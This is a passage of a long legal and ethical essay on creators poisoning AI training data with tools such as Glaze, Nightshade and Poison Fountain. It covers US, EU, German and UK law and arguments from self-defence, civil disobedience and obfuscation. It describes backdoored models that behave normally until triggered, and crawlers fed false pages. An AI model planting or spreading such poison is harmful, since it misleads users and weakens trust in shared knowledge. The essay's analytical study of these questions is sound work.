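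In June, Judge William Alsup found in the Anthropic case that training on books was fair and highly "transformative", meaning that it used them for a new purpose. He objected to the pirated library, which later led to the settlement. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*, mainly because the authors hadn't presented good evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing works.

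Chhabria's reasoning is more useful to illustrators than the result suggests. An artist whose clients have switched to AI pictures can point to the kind of harm he had in mind. But Alsup dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books.

These rulings don't bind other courts. Ropes & Gray reported in May 2026 that no appellate court had yet decided whether AI training is fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its 2025 report that courts should decide the question case by case.

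A ruling that training is fair use would not make poisoning illegal. Fair use is a defense to a claim of infringement. It doesn't require copyright owners to supply accurate copies, just as it doesn't require a novelist to make her book easy to scan. The ruling would matter if the poison did something otherwise unlawful, such as damaging a computer, because the creator could no longer argue that she was defending her copyright. If training is infringement, she could make that argument, but copyright law gives her a right to sue and no general right to damage the infringer's property.

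### Earlier fights over self-help

American publishers have long planted falsehoods in their own work. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company put four fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers, and a rival publisher reproduced them. The Supreme Court mentioned the trap without criticising it, though the telephone company lost because copyright doesn't protect bare facts. This is the precedent most favourable to poisoning, but four harmless listings that help prove copying are very different from thousands of pages meant to make a product worse.

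In the early 2000s, record companies hired firms to fill music-sharing networks with decoys, files that had the name of a hit song but contained silence, noise or a short loop. A decoy wasted a few minutes of the downloader's time but did not harm her other files. Congress never banned decoys. A lawmaker who accepts them should have no objection to a tarpit on a blogger's own site. Nightshade reaches the copier much as a decoy does, but its effects last longer.

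Self-help by the same industry also harmed a legitimate business. In 2008, servers belonging to MediaDefender, one of the decoy firms, flooded Revision3 with requests and knocked it offline for a holiday weekend. Revision3 was an internet television company that used file-sharing technology to distribute its own programmes legally.

In 2002, Representative Howard Berman of California proposed letting copyright owners go beyond decoys. His bill would have protected them from liability for blocking or disrupting the sharing of their works on public networks. They would have had to tell the Justice Department in advance which technologies they planned to use. The bill would not have protected them if they altered or deleted files on a user's computer, caused losses to anyone other than the file sharers, or did more than $50 of damage to a sharer's property each time. Critics called the bill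 a licence for vigilantes, and it never got out of committee.

Thus even a sponsor sympathetic to copyright owners would not have excused losses to bystanders. A Nightshade picture might have met his conditions if its only effect was to make one company's model worse, depending on whether altering a model's weights counts as altering a file, but code that left an innocent company with a security hole would not have. The bill also failed even though large, well-connected media companies were asking for help. Illustrators have much less influence in Congress, though they may get more sympathy.

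Sony BMG's copy protection is the clearest example of self-help that regulators punished. In 2005, a security researcher found that some of the company's music CDs installed a rootkit, software that hides itself from the operating system, on customers' computers. Malicious programs could use the rootkit to hide too. Sony BMG recalled the discs and settled lawsuits by customers and state governments. In a 2007 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, it agreed to pay customers up to $150 each for damage caused by trying to remove the software.

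Sony BMG harmed people who had paid for its music, and it hid the risk from them. A creator who sends secretly poisoned work to a licensed customer would be in a similar position. The case also led to a temporary exemption from section 1201. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress allowed people to bypass CD protections that created security flaws, so that they could investigate or fix the flaws. If a court decided that section 1201 protects poisoned pictures, AI companies would presumably ask for a similar exemption.

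More recent bills would have let victims of hacking "hack back". The best known, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, came before the House in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims a defence against criminal charges for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt an attack, provided they notified the FBI first. The defence would not have covered actions that destroyed other people's data or recklessly caused injury or financial loss, and people harmed by mistake could still have sued. Neither version passed. A common objection was that attackers often work through innocent people's computers, so a defender may strike the wrong one. This objection applies more strongly to data poisoning, because poisoners have even less control over whom they harm.

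Another part of the bill, much closer to data poisoning, would have allowed a defender to put a "beacon" in her own data so that a stolen copy reported its location. The beacon would not have been allowed to destroy data, create a backdoor or impair the essential functions of the thief's computer. By that standard, a hidden mark that helps an artist prove a company trained on her picture would be acceptable, and Glaze probably would be too. Whether Nightshade would be acceptable depends on whether drawing a subject correctly, such as a dog, is an essential function of an image generator.

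## European and British law

No European or British court appears to have ruled on protective poisoning. But EU law is clearer than American law about when a company may copy a work for AI training, and this affects whether a creator who poisons her work is resisting unlawful copying or sabotaging lawful copying.

### When a company may copy

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, one of its *Measures to adapt exceptions and limitations to the digital and cross-border environment*, covers text and data mining. (A directive tells EU countries what their own laws must achieve.) Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large amounts of text, pictures or other data. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose and keep the copy for as long as the mining requires. *The New Copyright Directive*, published by Wolters Kluwer, explains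 that this includes mining for commercial purposes.

This permission does not apply if the copyright owner has "expressly reserved" the work "in an appropriate manner", for example with a machine-readable notice for works on the open web. Lawyers still disagree about whether training a generative model counts as mining. The EU's AI Act implies that it does, since it requires developers to respect these reservations.

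Suppose a blogger in Lyon has a robots.txt file that excludes AI crawlers, and a company copies her posts for training anyway. If the file counts as a valid reservation, the company has infringed her copyright unless some other exception applies, and she can ask a court for damages and an order to stop. As in American law, she has no right to damage the company's model, but she doesn't have to supply accurate copies. If she had made no reservation, her poison would have harmed a company that was copying her posts lawfully.

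Her reservation doesn't bind universities, libraries and museums that mine works for scientific research. Article 3 of the same directive allows them to do this, and owners can't opt out. If her site serves false pages to every unfamiliar crawler, it will mislead some researchers who have a legal right to copy it. Owners may take only the measures necessary to protect their servers from such researchers, which might include limiting requests but would hardly include serving false text.

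The form of the notice matters too. LAION downloaded a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency whose terms of use banned automated copying. Kneschke sued and lost. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court found, among other things, that the agency's ban, written in ordinary language, was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021. Language models can now read such a sentence easily, so a court might decide differently about a picture copied today. A cloak probably isn't a reservation, even if software can detect it, because a reservation must be express.

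Bersh objects to the whole arrangement in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protects works automatically and forbids countries from requiring formalities, but Article 4 withholds protection from mining unless the owner posts a notice. Defenders could answer that the work keeps its copyright and that only one exception depends on the notice. Still, the rule is hard on an illustrator who has never heard of machine-readable reservations, or whose pictures circulate on sites she doesn't control.

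### Stripping a cloak

Article 6 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive protects technology designed to prevent or restrict uses that the copyright owner hasn't authorised. Unlike American law, it bans bypassing a copy control as well as supplying tools to do so. If Glaze qualified for this protection, a forger who knowingly removed it could be liable, along with the people who made the removal software.

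The measure must be "effective", which means that the owner controls use of the work through an access control or a protection process that achieves its aim. Examples include encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work". A cloak transforms the work, but the objections from American law apply here too, because it leaves the file easy to copy and hides only a style. An artist who has reserved her pictures has a better argument, because Article 4 then doesn't permit the training copies that the cloak spoils. A court might still doubt that a cloak is effective when an ordinary image model can remove it.

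It would also be difficult to defend Nightshade as proportionate. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law protects only proportionate measures, and told national courts to consider whether another measure would interfere less with other people's lawful activities. Unlike Glaze, Nightshade can spoil a model for people who copied nothing.

Legal protection for cloaks could also bring a duty that artists would dislike. According to an introductory paragraph of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790*, copyright owners should enable people to benefit from its exceptions, and governments should step in if they don't. An artist who cloaked her pictures without reserving her rights might therefore have to give AI companies uncloaked copies.

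### Whose data does a poisoner alter?

The main EU law on computer crime is *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). Two of its offences might apply to poisoning. Article 5 covers illegal data interference, which means deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data on a computer system, or making it inaccessible. Article 4 covers illegal system interference, which means seriously hindering or interrupting a system's functioning, for instance by "inputting" or transmitting data. For either offence, a person must act intentionally and "without right", which means without authorisation from the system's owner or another right holder, or against national law.

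An illustrator has the right to alter her own file on her own computer. It is less clear whether she interferes with the company's data when its software learns from that file. Model weights fit the directive's definition of computer data, and training on her picture changes them. But she could argue, as she could in America, that the company changed them itself.

She can also point out that Article 4 mentions inputting data and Article 5 doesn't, which suggests that supplying new data is an offence only if it seriously hinders a system. An image generator that draws cats when people ask for dogs still runs, so it may not be seriously hindered. A tarpit comes closer to an Article 4 offence because it ties up a crawler, at least until the crawler reaches a limit set by its operator.

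EU countries don't have to punish minor cases, and each may decide what is minor. The directive's examples include cases that cause insignificant damage, and all the protective poisoning documented so far fits that description. But if poisoning fell within these offences and caused serious damage, a member state probably couldn't legalise it. A national parliament in the EU therefore has less freedom to tolerate poisoning than the US Congress has.

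Under the directive, a developer is liable only if she designed a program primarily for committing one of these offences and intends people to use it that way. Glaze's developers could easily show another purpose. Given their stated aim, Poison Fountain's operators would have to argue that poisoning isn't an offence.

### The German offences

Germany has its own versions in sections 303a and 303b of its Criminal Code. Section 303a makes it an offence to unlawfully delete, suppress or alter data, or make it unusable. The text doesn't specify whose data, but German lawyers generally read it as data that someone else has the right to control, since otherwise people could commit a crime by deleting their own files.

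Section 303b, on computer sabotage, fits poisoning better. A person commits one version of the offence by entering or transmitting data with the intention of harming another person, and thereby disrupting data processing of substantial importance to someone else. A prosecutor could use it without proving that the poisoner altered any weights. Intent to harm would be hard to prove against a Glaze user but easy to prove against Poison Fountain's operators.

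The German text also requires the disruption to be considerable ("erheblich"), a word missing from the English translation published by the legal database juris. A few poisoned pictures in a collection of billions wouldn't cause considerable disruption. Prosecutors normally wait for the victim to ask for a prosecution, so an AI company would have to find the poison first. It might then decide not to ask, to avoid explaining in court why it had trained on the picture.

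There seems to be little German discussion of how these offences apply. *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, a student presentation (Schöttner, 2026), lists both as possible charges but leaves open whether changing one's own data can be unlawful.

German self-defence law might help a creator who has reserved her work. It allows people to do what is necessary to stop a current unlawful attack, and it can cover automatic devices that take effect only during the attack. Her reservation could decide the case, because it is usually what makes scraping for commercial training unlawful. But self-defence justifies harm only to the attacker, and a court would probably ask why she hadn't blocked the crawler instead.

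### The Computer Misuse Act

Britain's main hacking law, the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990), is stricter about the defendant's state of mind. Under section 3, a person commits an offence if she does something in relation to a computer that she knows is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. In English criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a risk and unreasonably taking it. A Nightshade user who only wanted to deter scraping may still be reckless, because she knows what the tool can do to a model.

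Impairment is probably easy to show, since a poisoned model is a program that works worse. It is harder to show that the act was unauthorised, which means that the person was not responsible for the computer and did not have consent from someone who was. An artist is responsible for her own website, so a prosecutor would have to argue that publishing a picture there is also an act in relation to the AI company's computer. The Act also covers causing an act to be done, which helps the prosecutor a little.

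The closest British ruling is the High Court of Justice's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon, a 16-year-old, used a program to send an estimated five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. Most of them seemed to come from the company's human resources manager. His lawyer argued that the company had consented to receiving them by running a server that accepted emails. The court disagreed. Mr Justice Jack compared the server to a letter box, and said that a householder who has one doesn't consent to somebody choking it with rubbish. He suggested considering how the company would have answered if Lennon had first asked to send the emails.

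An AI company would refuse if an artist asked whether she could damage its model. But Lennon, like the union in the American case, sent his messages uninvited, while an AI company's crawler fetches the artist's picture itself. The other judge, Lord Justice Keene, thought that a company might be consenting to emails that are merely unwanted if it hadn't set up its server to exclude them. A developer whose crawler collects everything is in a similar position, although Keene didn't extend this reasoning to emails that harm the server.

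In *Lennon*, the court also applied an older version of section 3 and decided only that Lennon had a case to answer. Section 3 probably doesn't cover an artist who posts an altered picture on her own site, especially next to a notice excluding crawlers. The legal risk is greater for someone who uploads poisoned files directly to a company's system.

Pretending to be someone else adds to the risk. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that data becomes unreliable if a computer records it as coming from one person when it came from another. This applies to someone who posts false medical advice under a doctor's name, but not to an artist who poisons pictures under her own name.

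Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious harm, including illness and injury, if the person intended the harm or was reckless about it. The act doesn't have to be the direct or main cause. A programmer who planted a flaw in medical code couldn't defend herself just by pointing out that a company had trained a model on the code and a hospital had used the model. Prosecutors would still have to prove that her act was unauthorised.

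Britain is also stricter than the EU with toolmakers. Supplying a program is an offence if the supplier merely believes people are likely to use it for computer misuse. Prosecutors look at whether the program has widespread legitimate uses, which would favour Glaze, and whether its developers made it solely to commit an offence. They also consider the public interest, including how much damage was done and whether the suspect mainly wanted money or hid her identity, so an illustrator who signs her work and earns nothing from the poison is an unlikely target.

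| Offence | Required state of mind | Main obstacle to convicting a creator | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data interference | Intent | The company's own software changed the weights | Set by each country: at least 2 years, or 5 for serious damage |
| EU system interference | Intent | A poisoned model still runs | The same |
| German computer sabotage by entering data | Intention to harm someone | The disruption must be considerable | 3 years, 5 if it affects an important business operation, 10 in especially serious cases |
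| British section 3 | Intent or recklessness, plus knowledge that the act is unauthorised | She published the work on her own site | 10 years |

### British copyright reform

British copyright law has no general exception for commercial AI training. Its exception for text and data mining, introduced in 2014, covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies an illustrator's pictures in Britain to train a commercial model therefore normally needs her permission, even if she has not posted a notice forbidding it.

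The UK government wanted to change this. In December 2024 it began a consultation in which it preferred an opt-out rule like the EU's, and the creative industries objected strongly. In March 2026 the government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, report that the government no longer prefers the opt-out and plans no new training exception for now.

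Nothing has replaced the plan. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law making developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August 2026 that it was still considering such a duty and was reviewing how creators can control their work online. It promised not to change copyright law unless it was confident the changes would work for both creators and the AI industry. The House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) records that in October the chair of a parliamentary committee had to ask which minister was in charge of the subject.

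Existing British copyright law covers only copying that takes place in Britain, which leaves a large gap. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It then failed to persuade the High Court that the finished model was an infringing copy. Getty's appeal is due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty loses again, a British illustrator may have strong rights against companies that train in London but very weak ones against companies that train in California.

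A rule that allowed poisoning only behind a notice would work differently in Britain than in the EU, where the notice also determines whether most commercial data mining is lawful. Commercial copying without permission is normally unlawful in Britain anyway, so the notice would mainly warn the people who run crawlers.

### What the AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15(5) applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and many medical devices that use AI. As Schöttner quotes it, their protections must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data. The article also covers tampering with ready-made models that developers build on, so a company that turns a general language model into a diagnostic tool must consider the risk that the model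 was already poisoned.

Ordinary chatbots and image generators aren't usually high-risk, but developers of general-purpose models must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including Article 4 reservations, and publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also signed a voluntary code in which they promise to follow robots.txt when they crawl, but Meta refused to sign it.

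Under the EU's AI Act, only developers of models with "systemic risk" must provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ calculations, which only the largest models need. A small developer who trains an existing open image model further on scraped pictures generally has no such duty, though she is more exposed to Nightshade than a large company.

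The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act originally scheduled its high-risk rules to start in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone relying on Article 15(5) should check the current consolidated text.

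Schöttner describes these rules as "mostly provider side". The Act requires developers to defend themselves against poisoning but doesn't make poisoning an offence. That doesn't make poisoning legal, because the criminal laws above can still apply, as can ordinary civil claims, which weren't designed for poisoning.

Still, regulating developers makes sense for protective poisoning. A company that obeys reservations will avoid much of the poison from creators who make them, so meeting its copyright duty also improves its security. This works less well when someone has copied a picture into a public dataset without the notice reserving rights, and it doesn't work at all for Poison Fountain, which gives crawlers no real robots.txt to obey.

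The EU's new product liability rules may matter more than the AI Act to people injured by a poisoned model. The rules cover software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The maker must pay in full even if a third party, such as a poisoner, contributed to the harm. If the maker could find the poisoner, it could then try to recover the money from them.

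## Whether poisoning can be justified as self-defence or protest

A lot of protective poisoning is probably lawful, or at least hard to prosecute, but that doesn't make it right. Its supporters usually justify it as self-defence or protest by creators. They can also borrow an argument from older privacy debates, in which philosophers defended people who feed false data to companies that watch them.

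### Defending one's own work

The British writer Afua Hirsch (2026), in *Protect Writers*, says she has waged a "war of sabotage" against AI since her work turned up in LibGen, a pirate library. Her methods include Sans AI, a font that looks normal to readers but contains hidden code. T.J. Thomson, who teaches visual communication, and co-authors compare data poisoning to the jagged make-up people wear to confuse facial recognition cameras. They suggest seeing poisoning as a response to an intrusion on artists' "fundamental moral rights".

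The self-defence argument rests on three claims. The work belongs to the creator, so she may alter it as she likes. A company that takes it against her stated wishes has been warned. And the poison has no effect until someone trains on the work, so it harms only those who take it.

The weakest part of the self-defence argument is the claim that poisoning hurts only those who take the work. An AI company's customers get whatever its model has learned, so poisoning can hurt them too, even if the creator owns the work. Suppose a man keeps stealing a colleague's labelled lunch from the office fridge, and she fills the next sandwich with chilli. Most people would be on her side. They would feel differently if she used rat poison, or if she knew that he sold the sandwiches to other people, as an AI company sells the use of its model.

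Philosophers generally accept harm in self-defence only if it is necessary to stop a wrong and proportionate to it. A blogger who could block crawlers would struggle to show that poisoning is necessary. An illustrator whose pictures strangers have reposted on other sites has a stronger case, because blocking can't protect those copies.

Poisoning doesn't stop a company from taking pictures, because the company has already copied them by the time its model draws dogs wrongly. Nightshade therefore works more like a deterrent or a punishment than a defence, and a deterrent only works with a visible warning. Glaze is closer to self-defence, because it is meant to prevent imitation of an artist's style.

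Proportionality is easier to show, at least for harm to the company. Having a slightly worse image generator is a small loss compared with losing a career as an illustrator. Retraining a large model could cost millions, but thousands of illustrators would probably have to poison their work to make that necessary, and their combined losses would also be large.

A handful of poisoned files won't hurt bystanders or deter a company, but enough poison to worry the company may also reach its customers. Nightshade is fairly easy to defend on this count, because someone who asks an image generator for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake and loses very little. A hidden flaw in medical software is harder to defend because it could seriously injure someone, as the shotgun in the Iowa farmhouse did.

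Justifying poisoning as self-defence or protest assumes that training without permission wrongs the creator. Someone who thinks a machine should be as free as an art student to learn from public pictures will see no attack to defend against. A court ruling that training is fair use wouldn't settle that disagreement, because the law permits many things that are wrong.

### Strikes, sabotage and disobedience

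Claire Tanner compares data poisoning to historic protests in an April 2026 article for The Conversation, which Stuff (2026) republished. Her examples include the 13-month bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus in Alabama, hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls, and farm workers who broke machinery. The underlying argument is that people may disrupt a system that exploits them if it ignores their objections, and that AI companies exploit creators in this way.

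Protest by sabotage has long hurt bystanders, such as the guests who got salt in their coffee, but that alone doesn't make it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* notes that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may do more harm than minor vandalism. But someone who gets a poisoned answer may not know that anything is wrong, whereas a guest tastes the salt at once and a patient can tell that no ambulance has come. The comparison with salt and strikes therefore works much better when poisoning makes a model draw a dog badly, which users can see, than when it puts a hidden security hole in the code the model writes.

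Anonymous use of Nightshade fails two of the best-known conditions for civil disobedience, which were set by the philosopher John Rawls. He compared civil disobedience to public speech, because protesters are appealing to the majority's sense of justice. In a passage reproduced in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he wrote that people engage in it openly and "with fair notice". He also expected them to accept punishment, to show that they oppose one injustice and not the whole legal system.

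A creator could meet these conditions, though. She could put her name on her site, warn that crawlers may receive false pages, and accept the consequences if a company sued.

Some philosophers don't require protesters to give advance notice, because the police would stop anti-nuclear activists who announced that they were about to enter a military base. They accept protesters who act secretly and take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did when he leaked secrets about American surveillance. A poisoner could likewise publish a list of her altered files after a model came out, which would help engineers repair the model.

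Rawls set further conditions that poisoning would probably not meet. The injustice had to be serious, long-standing and obvious to everyone, and legal protest had to have failed. He thought racial segregation qualified but economic inequality did not, so training AI on creators' work without paying them probably wouldn't either. Critics find these conditions far too narrow. Rawls also had laws and government policies in mind, while some critics accept private targets such as banks and health insurers as well.

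Civil disobedience also involves breaking the law, and an illustrator who posts Nightshade pictures may not be breaking any. If she isn't, she is protesting legally, like someone who joins a boycott, and doesn't have to meet Rawls's conditions. A ban would turn some people who now protest lawfully into civil disobedients.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and a duty to help people in danger, can also require people to resist injustice, sometimes covertly. She calls principled lawbreaking "uncivil disobedience" when it is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. On this view, secrecy doesn't rule out poisoning, but each kind of uncivil act needs its own justification.

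Tree-spiking, which the encyclopedia discusses, is uncomfortably close to data poisoning. Activists drive metal spikes into trees to make them dangerous to saw, mainly to prevent logging rather than to send a message. In 1987 a saw blade at a California mill hit a spike and shattered, badly injuring a worker named George Alexander. He hadn't chosen which trees to cut, and nobody proved who had put the spike there. Activists who announced their spikes could hope that the company would leave the trees alone, but a secret spike mostly endangered the person at the saw.

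Edyvane and Kulenovic offer a more precise test for secret lawbreaking in *Disruptive Disobedience* (2017). They defend lawbreaking that disrupts a practice that shuts citizens out of something they need to take part fully in society, such as education or public spaces, and they consider secrecy legitimate if it makes the disruption more effective.

Edyvane and Kulenovic apply this test to Aaron Swartz, an activist who hid a laptop in a closet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and downloaded 4.8 million academic articles, apparently to share them. He may pass, because sharing the articles would have ended the exclusion of people who couldn't pay. By contrast, members of the hacker group Anonymous flooded PayPal's website because it had refused to serve WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. Edyvane and Kulenovic regard this as retaliation, and say the hackers could have protested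 openly instead. They conclude that their theory doesn't justify the attack, but don't claim that nothing could.

Poisoners look more like the PayPal hackers than like Swartz. A worse model doesn't give an illustrator her clients back, or a say in how companies use her work. It is also somewhat ironic to use Swartz's defence for people who want more control over copying, since he wanted less.

The best reply comes from another part of the same paper, where Edyvane and Kulenovic argue that citizens are also shut out when special interests dominate decisions about copyright. Artists could say this about AI companies. Poisoning also needs some secrecy, because companies will filter out any poisoned work they recognise. Edyvane and Kulenovic don't require protesters to exhaust every legal option first. In a democracy there is always another election or lawsuit to wait for, so a strict rule of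 last resort would forbid almost all disobedience. Even so, the artists would have to show that poisoning undermines their exclusion from these decisions and doesn't just punish the companies that benefit from it.

### Noise as a weapon of the weak

In *Obfuscation*, Brunton and Nissenbaum (2015) defend people who add misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. Nissenbaum helped create TrackMeNot, a program that sends search engines fake queries to hide the user's real ones. The book borrows the phrase "weapons of the weak" from the political scientist James Scott, who studied how peasants resisted landlords by working slowly, pilfering and pretending not to understand orders. On this view, people may resist data collection in similar ways when they can't refuse it, don't know where their data goes and can't afford lawyers.

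The authors take the charge of dishonesty seriously, but reply that most people would excuse a lie that resists coercion or exploitation. The obfuscator must have a good aim and use proportionate means, and should look for less harmful ones.

To judge whether a tool's users are free riding, Brunton and Nissenbaum ask whether other people can use it too and whether those who don't end up worse off. Nightshade does well on both questions, since anyone can download it and one artist's use doesn't make other artists easier to copy. If a tool did push a company towards less protected people, Brunton and Nissenbaum would mostly blame the company, as one blames the predator and not the faster prey.

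Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that adding noise to a database is wrongful pollution only if the data deserves more protection than whatever the obfuscator is defending. A company can't establish that just by saying it collected the data. But if the database serves the public, as health records do, the obfuscator has to justify the damage. They add that noise that spoils only the obfuscator's own data raises fewer problems than noise that affects other people or the whole system.

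By that standard, Glaze is easier to defend than Nightshade, and Poison Fountain is the hardest to defend because its errors have nothing to do with any particular creator's data. TrackMeNot's fake queries mislead only the search engine, which has no particular right to know what its users are curious about, while false documentation can mislead a programmer who relies on it.

When ethics alone can't resolve a conflict between interests, Brunton and Nissenbaum turn to another of Rawls's ideas, that a just society chooses the policy under which the worst-off do best. They count people who know little about what happens to their data among the worst-off. An illustrator facing a large AI company fits this description, but so does a patient who gets medical advice from a chatbot because she can't afford a doctor, and who also can't tell what data the model learned from.

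In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2018), Neil Chilson disputes the whole argument. He thinks obfuscation may help the powerful more than the weak, because they have more to hide and more resources. The book's examples include pro-government bots that drowned out Russian protesters on Twitter. He also thinks resisting companies is much harder to justify than resisting states, because targeted advertising is far less harmful than targeted killing.

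Chilson's best point is about free riding. Brunton and Nissenbaum ask whether one person's noise hurts other users, while Chilson asks what would happen if everyone poisoned their pages. Developers could then no longer learn much from the open web, and the services that depend on it would get worse for everyone, including the poisoners. Creators might answer that companies would then have to pay for clean data, as they should have done all along, but a university team or a volunteer project couldn't afford to.

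In their review *Privacy's Trust Gap*, the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog make a milder criticism. They call privacy through obfuscation "at most a second-best kind", because good rules and design would protect people without noise. This objection has little force for people who don't have good rules yet, but it implies that the excuse for poisoning gets weaker as the law improves.

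### Users and shared knowledge

The strongest argument against poisoning is that it uses people who have done nothing wrong. A bad model hurts a company mainly because its customers get bad answers, so harming them may be part of how poisoning works, not just a side effect. A strike also puts pressure on a company through its customers, but strikers withdraw a service openly, while a poisoner lets people keep trusting a service she has tried to make inaccurate.

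Defenders can reply that they want the company to discover the problem in testing, before any user sees a false answer, then pay for the repair and learn to ask permission. Many artists do hope for this, but it conflicts with using poison designed to escape detection, because the better the poison hides from the company's engineers, the more likely it is to reach users.

TechRadar describes poisoning as less of a concern for ordinary chatbots than for systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. An illustrator's website is unlikely to be in such a dataset, but a hospital may well build its system on a general model, and the system would then inherit whatever that model learned from the web.

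The objection about shared knowledge applies even if nobody gets hurt. Archives, search engines, translators and researchers all use the open web, which works partly because most people who publish on it aren't trying to mislead. Each deliberate falsehood makes everyone else check a little more. Defenders of poisoning answer that AI companies have already filled the web with machine-written junk. That is a reason to be angry with the companies, but adding falsehoods still makes the web worse for everyone else.

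Critics also fear that poisoning by artists will encourage people with worse motives. The simplest version of this worry is weak, because propagandists and fraudsters don't need an artist's example. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, recalls that in 2016, long before Nightshade, trolls flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with racist and misogynistic messages to corrupt what it learned.

A stronger version of the argument is that if sincere belief in a cause justifies planting falsehoods in training data, it also justifies an opponent of vaccines who plants false medical claims because he thinks he is protecting children. Artists need a reason that he can't use. They could point out that they alter only their own work, but he might do that too. They could also argue that the errors they introduce can't seriously injure anyone, which he can't truthfully say.

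### Whether developers carry the blame

Many defenders blame the companies that train on pages nobody has checked. In a January 2026 discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, started by atomic128 on the forum Hacker News, one commenter asked what would happen if someone died after following a poisoned model's medical advice. Another replied that several people would have to make decisions before bad training data could affect anyone's life. Dan Angus, a professor of digital communication in Australia, told The Conversation in 2024 that data poisoning is a response to a larger ethical problem in computer science, a culture that treats anybody's data as fair game.

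This reply is right about the companies. A developer that takes strangers' pages without asking can't complain that those strangers owed it the truth. The developer also profits from the model and can test it before selling it. Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax, which Schneier reported, involved retrieval rather than training, but it shows how readily companies pass on unchecked pages.

But a developer's carelessness doesn't necessarily reduce the poisoner's blame. If a builder ignores safety checks and someone else loosens a bolt, both are responsible when the scaffold falls. The developer's carelessness excuses the poisoner more when the harm was remote, or when she posted a clear warning for crawlers and chose errors that could do little damage. It excuses her much less if she was counting on that carelessness to let a dangerous error through.

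### Payment or damage

In the same Hacker News discussion, one commenter compared poisoning to copy protection, because companies that pay for the data get the real thing and only those that steal it get poison. Another commenter replied that Poison Fountain's website "doesn't read like that at all". Poison Fountain's stated aim is to damage AI systems, and it doesn't offer to stop if companies pay.

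A creator who wants consent has reason to announce her terms, give unpoisoned files to companies that accept them, and avoid harming anyone else. Someone who wants to damage AI has reason to hide the poison, spread it as widely as possible, and harm even companies that license their data. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would stop if every company asked permission.

A poisoner's motive helps to predict what she will do next, and it affects which justification she can offer. Some philosophers would object that motives don't make an act right or wrong, and a single faulty program does the same harm whether an aggrieved author or an opponent of AI wrote it. But self-defence and the demand for payment both depend on a wrong that a company can stop committing, so Poison Fountain's operators need a different argument.

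People who forward crawlers to Poison Fountain may have different motives from its operators. A blogger might join only because a company copied her posts. Her reasons may be better than the operators', but she is still helping to distribute poison she hasn't chosen.

### Poisoning AI to protect humanity

Poison Fountain's operators justify the damage by citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species. An insider told The Register that the technology has spread too widely to stop and that "what's left is weapons", as Futurism reports.

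The best version of their argument assumes only that advanced AI has some chance of killing everyone and that worse training data would slow its development. Slower development would give governments and researchers more time to make AI safe. One Hacker News commenter argued that every period in which AI is worse allows an equal period for "a real action". With eight billion lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average. A few wrong answers about computer code might seem a minor harm by comparison.

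However, by the same calculation, poison that *raised* the risk by one in a billion would lead to eight deaths. The argument therefore depends entirely on whether poisoning makes a catastrophe less likely, and there are good reasons to fear that it does the opposite.

People who fear AI mostly fear systems that are very capable and don't do what their makers intend. Poisoning would help if it made models less capable in general. In the experiments with 250 documents, though, the backdoored models worked normally until someone used the trigger, so they were as capable as before but less trustworthy. Poisoning may also lead developers to build better filters, and it probably harms small developers more than it harms the large companies with the most powerful models.

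The operators could reply that unreliable models are safer because people won't trust them with important jobs. "Loss in trust of LLM output cannot come soon enough," wrote one commenter (an LLM is a large language model). Poisoning could reduce trust in this way if the errors were frequent and obvious. Rare, well-hidden errors would leave people's trust intact, at least until they caused a disaster, which would also harm people.

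If, as the insider says, AI can't be stopped because it has already spread around the world, poisoning won't stop it either. Anyone can keep using the models that exist now, and developers can keep training on data they collected years ago. Poison could still slow the next generation of models, but only if it got through developers' filters in large amounts, and nobody has shown that it does.

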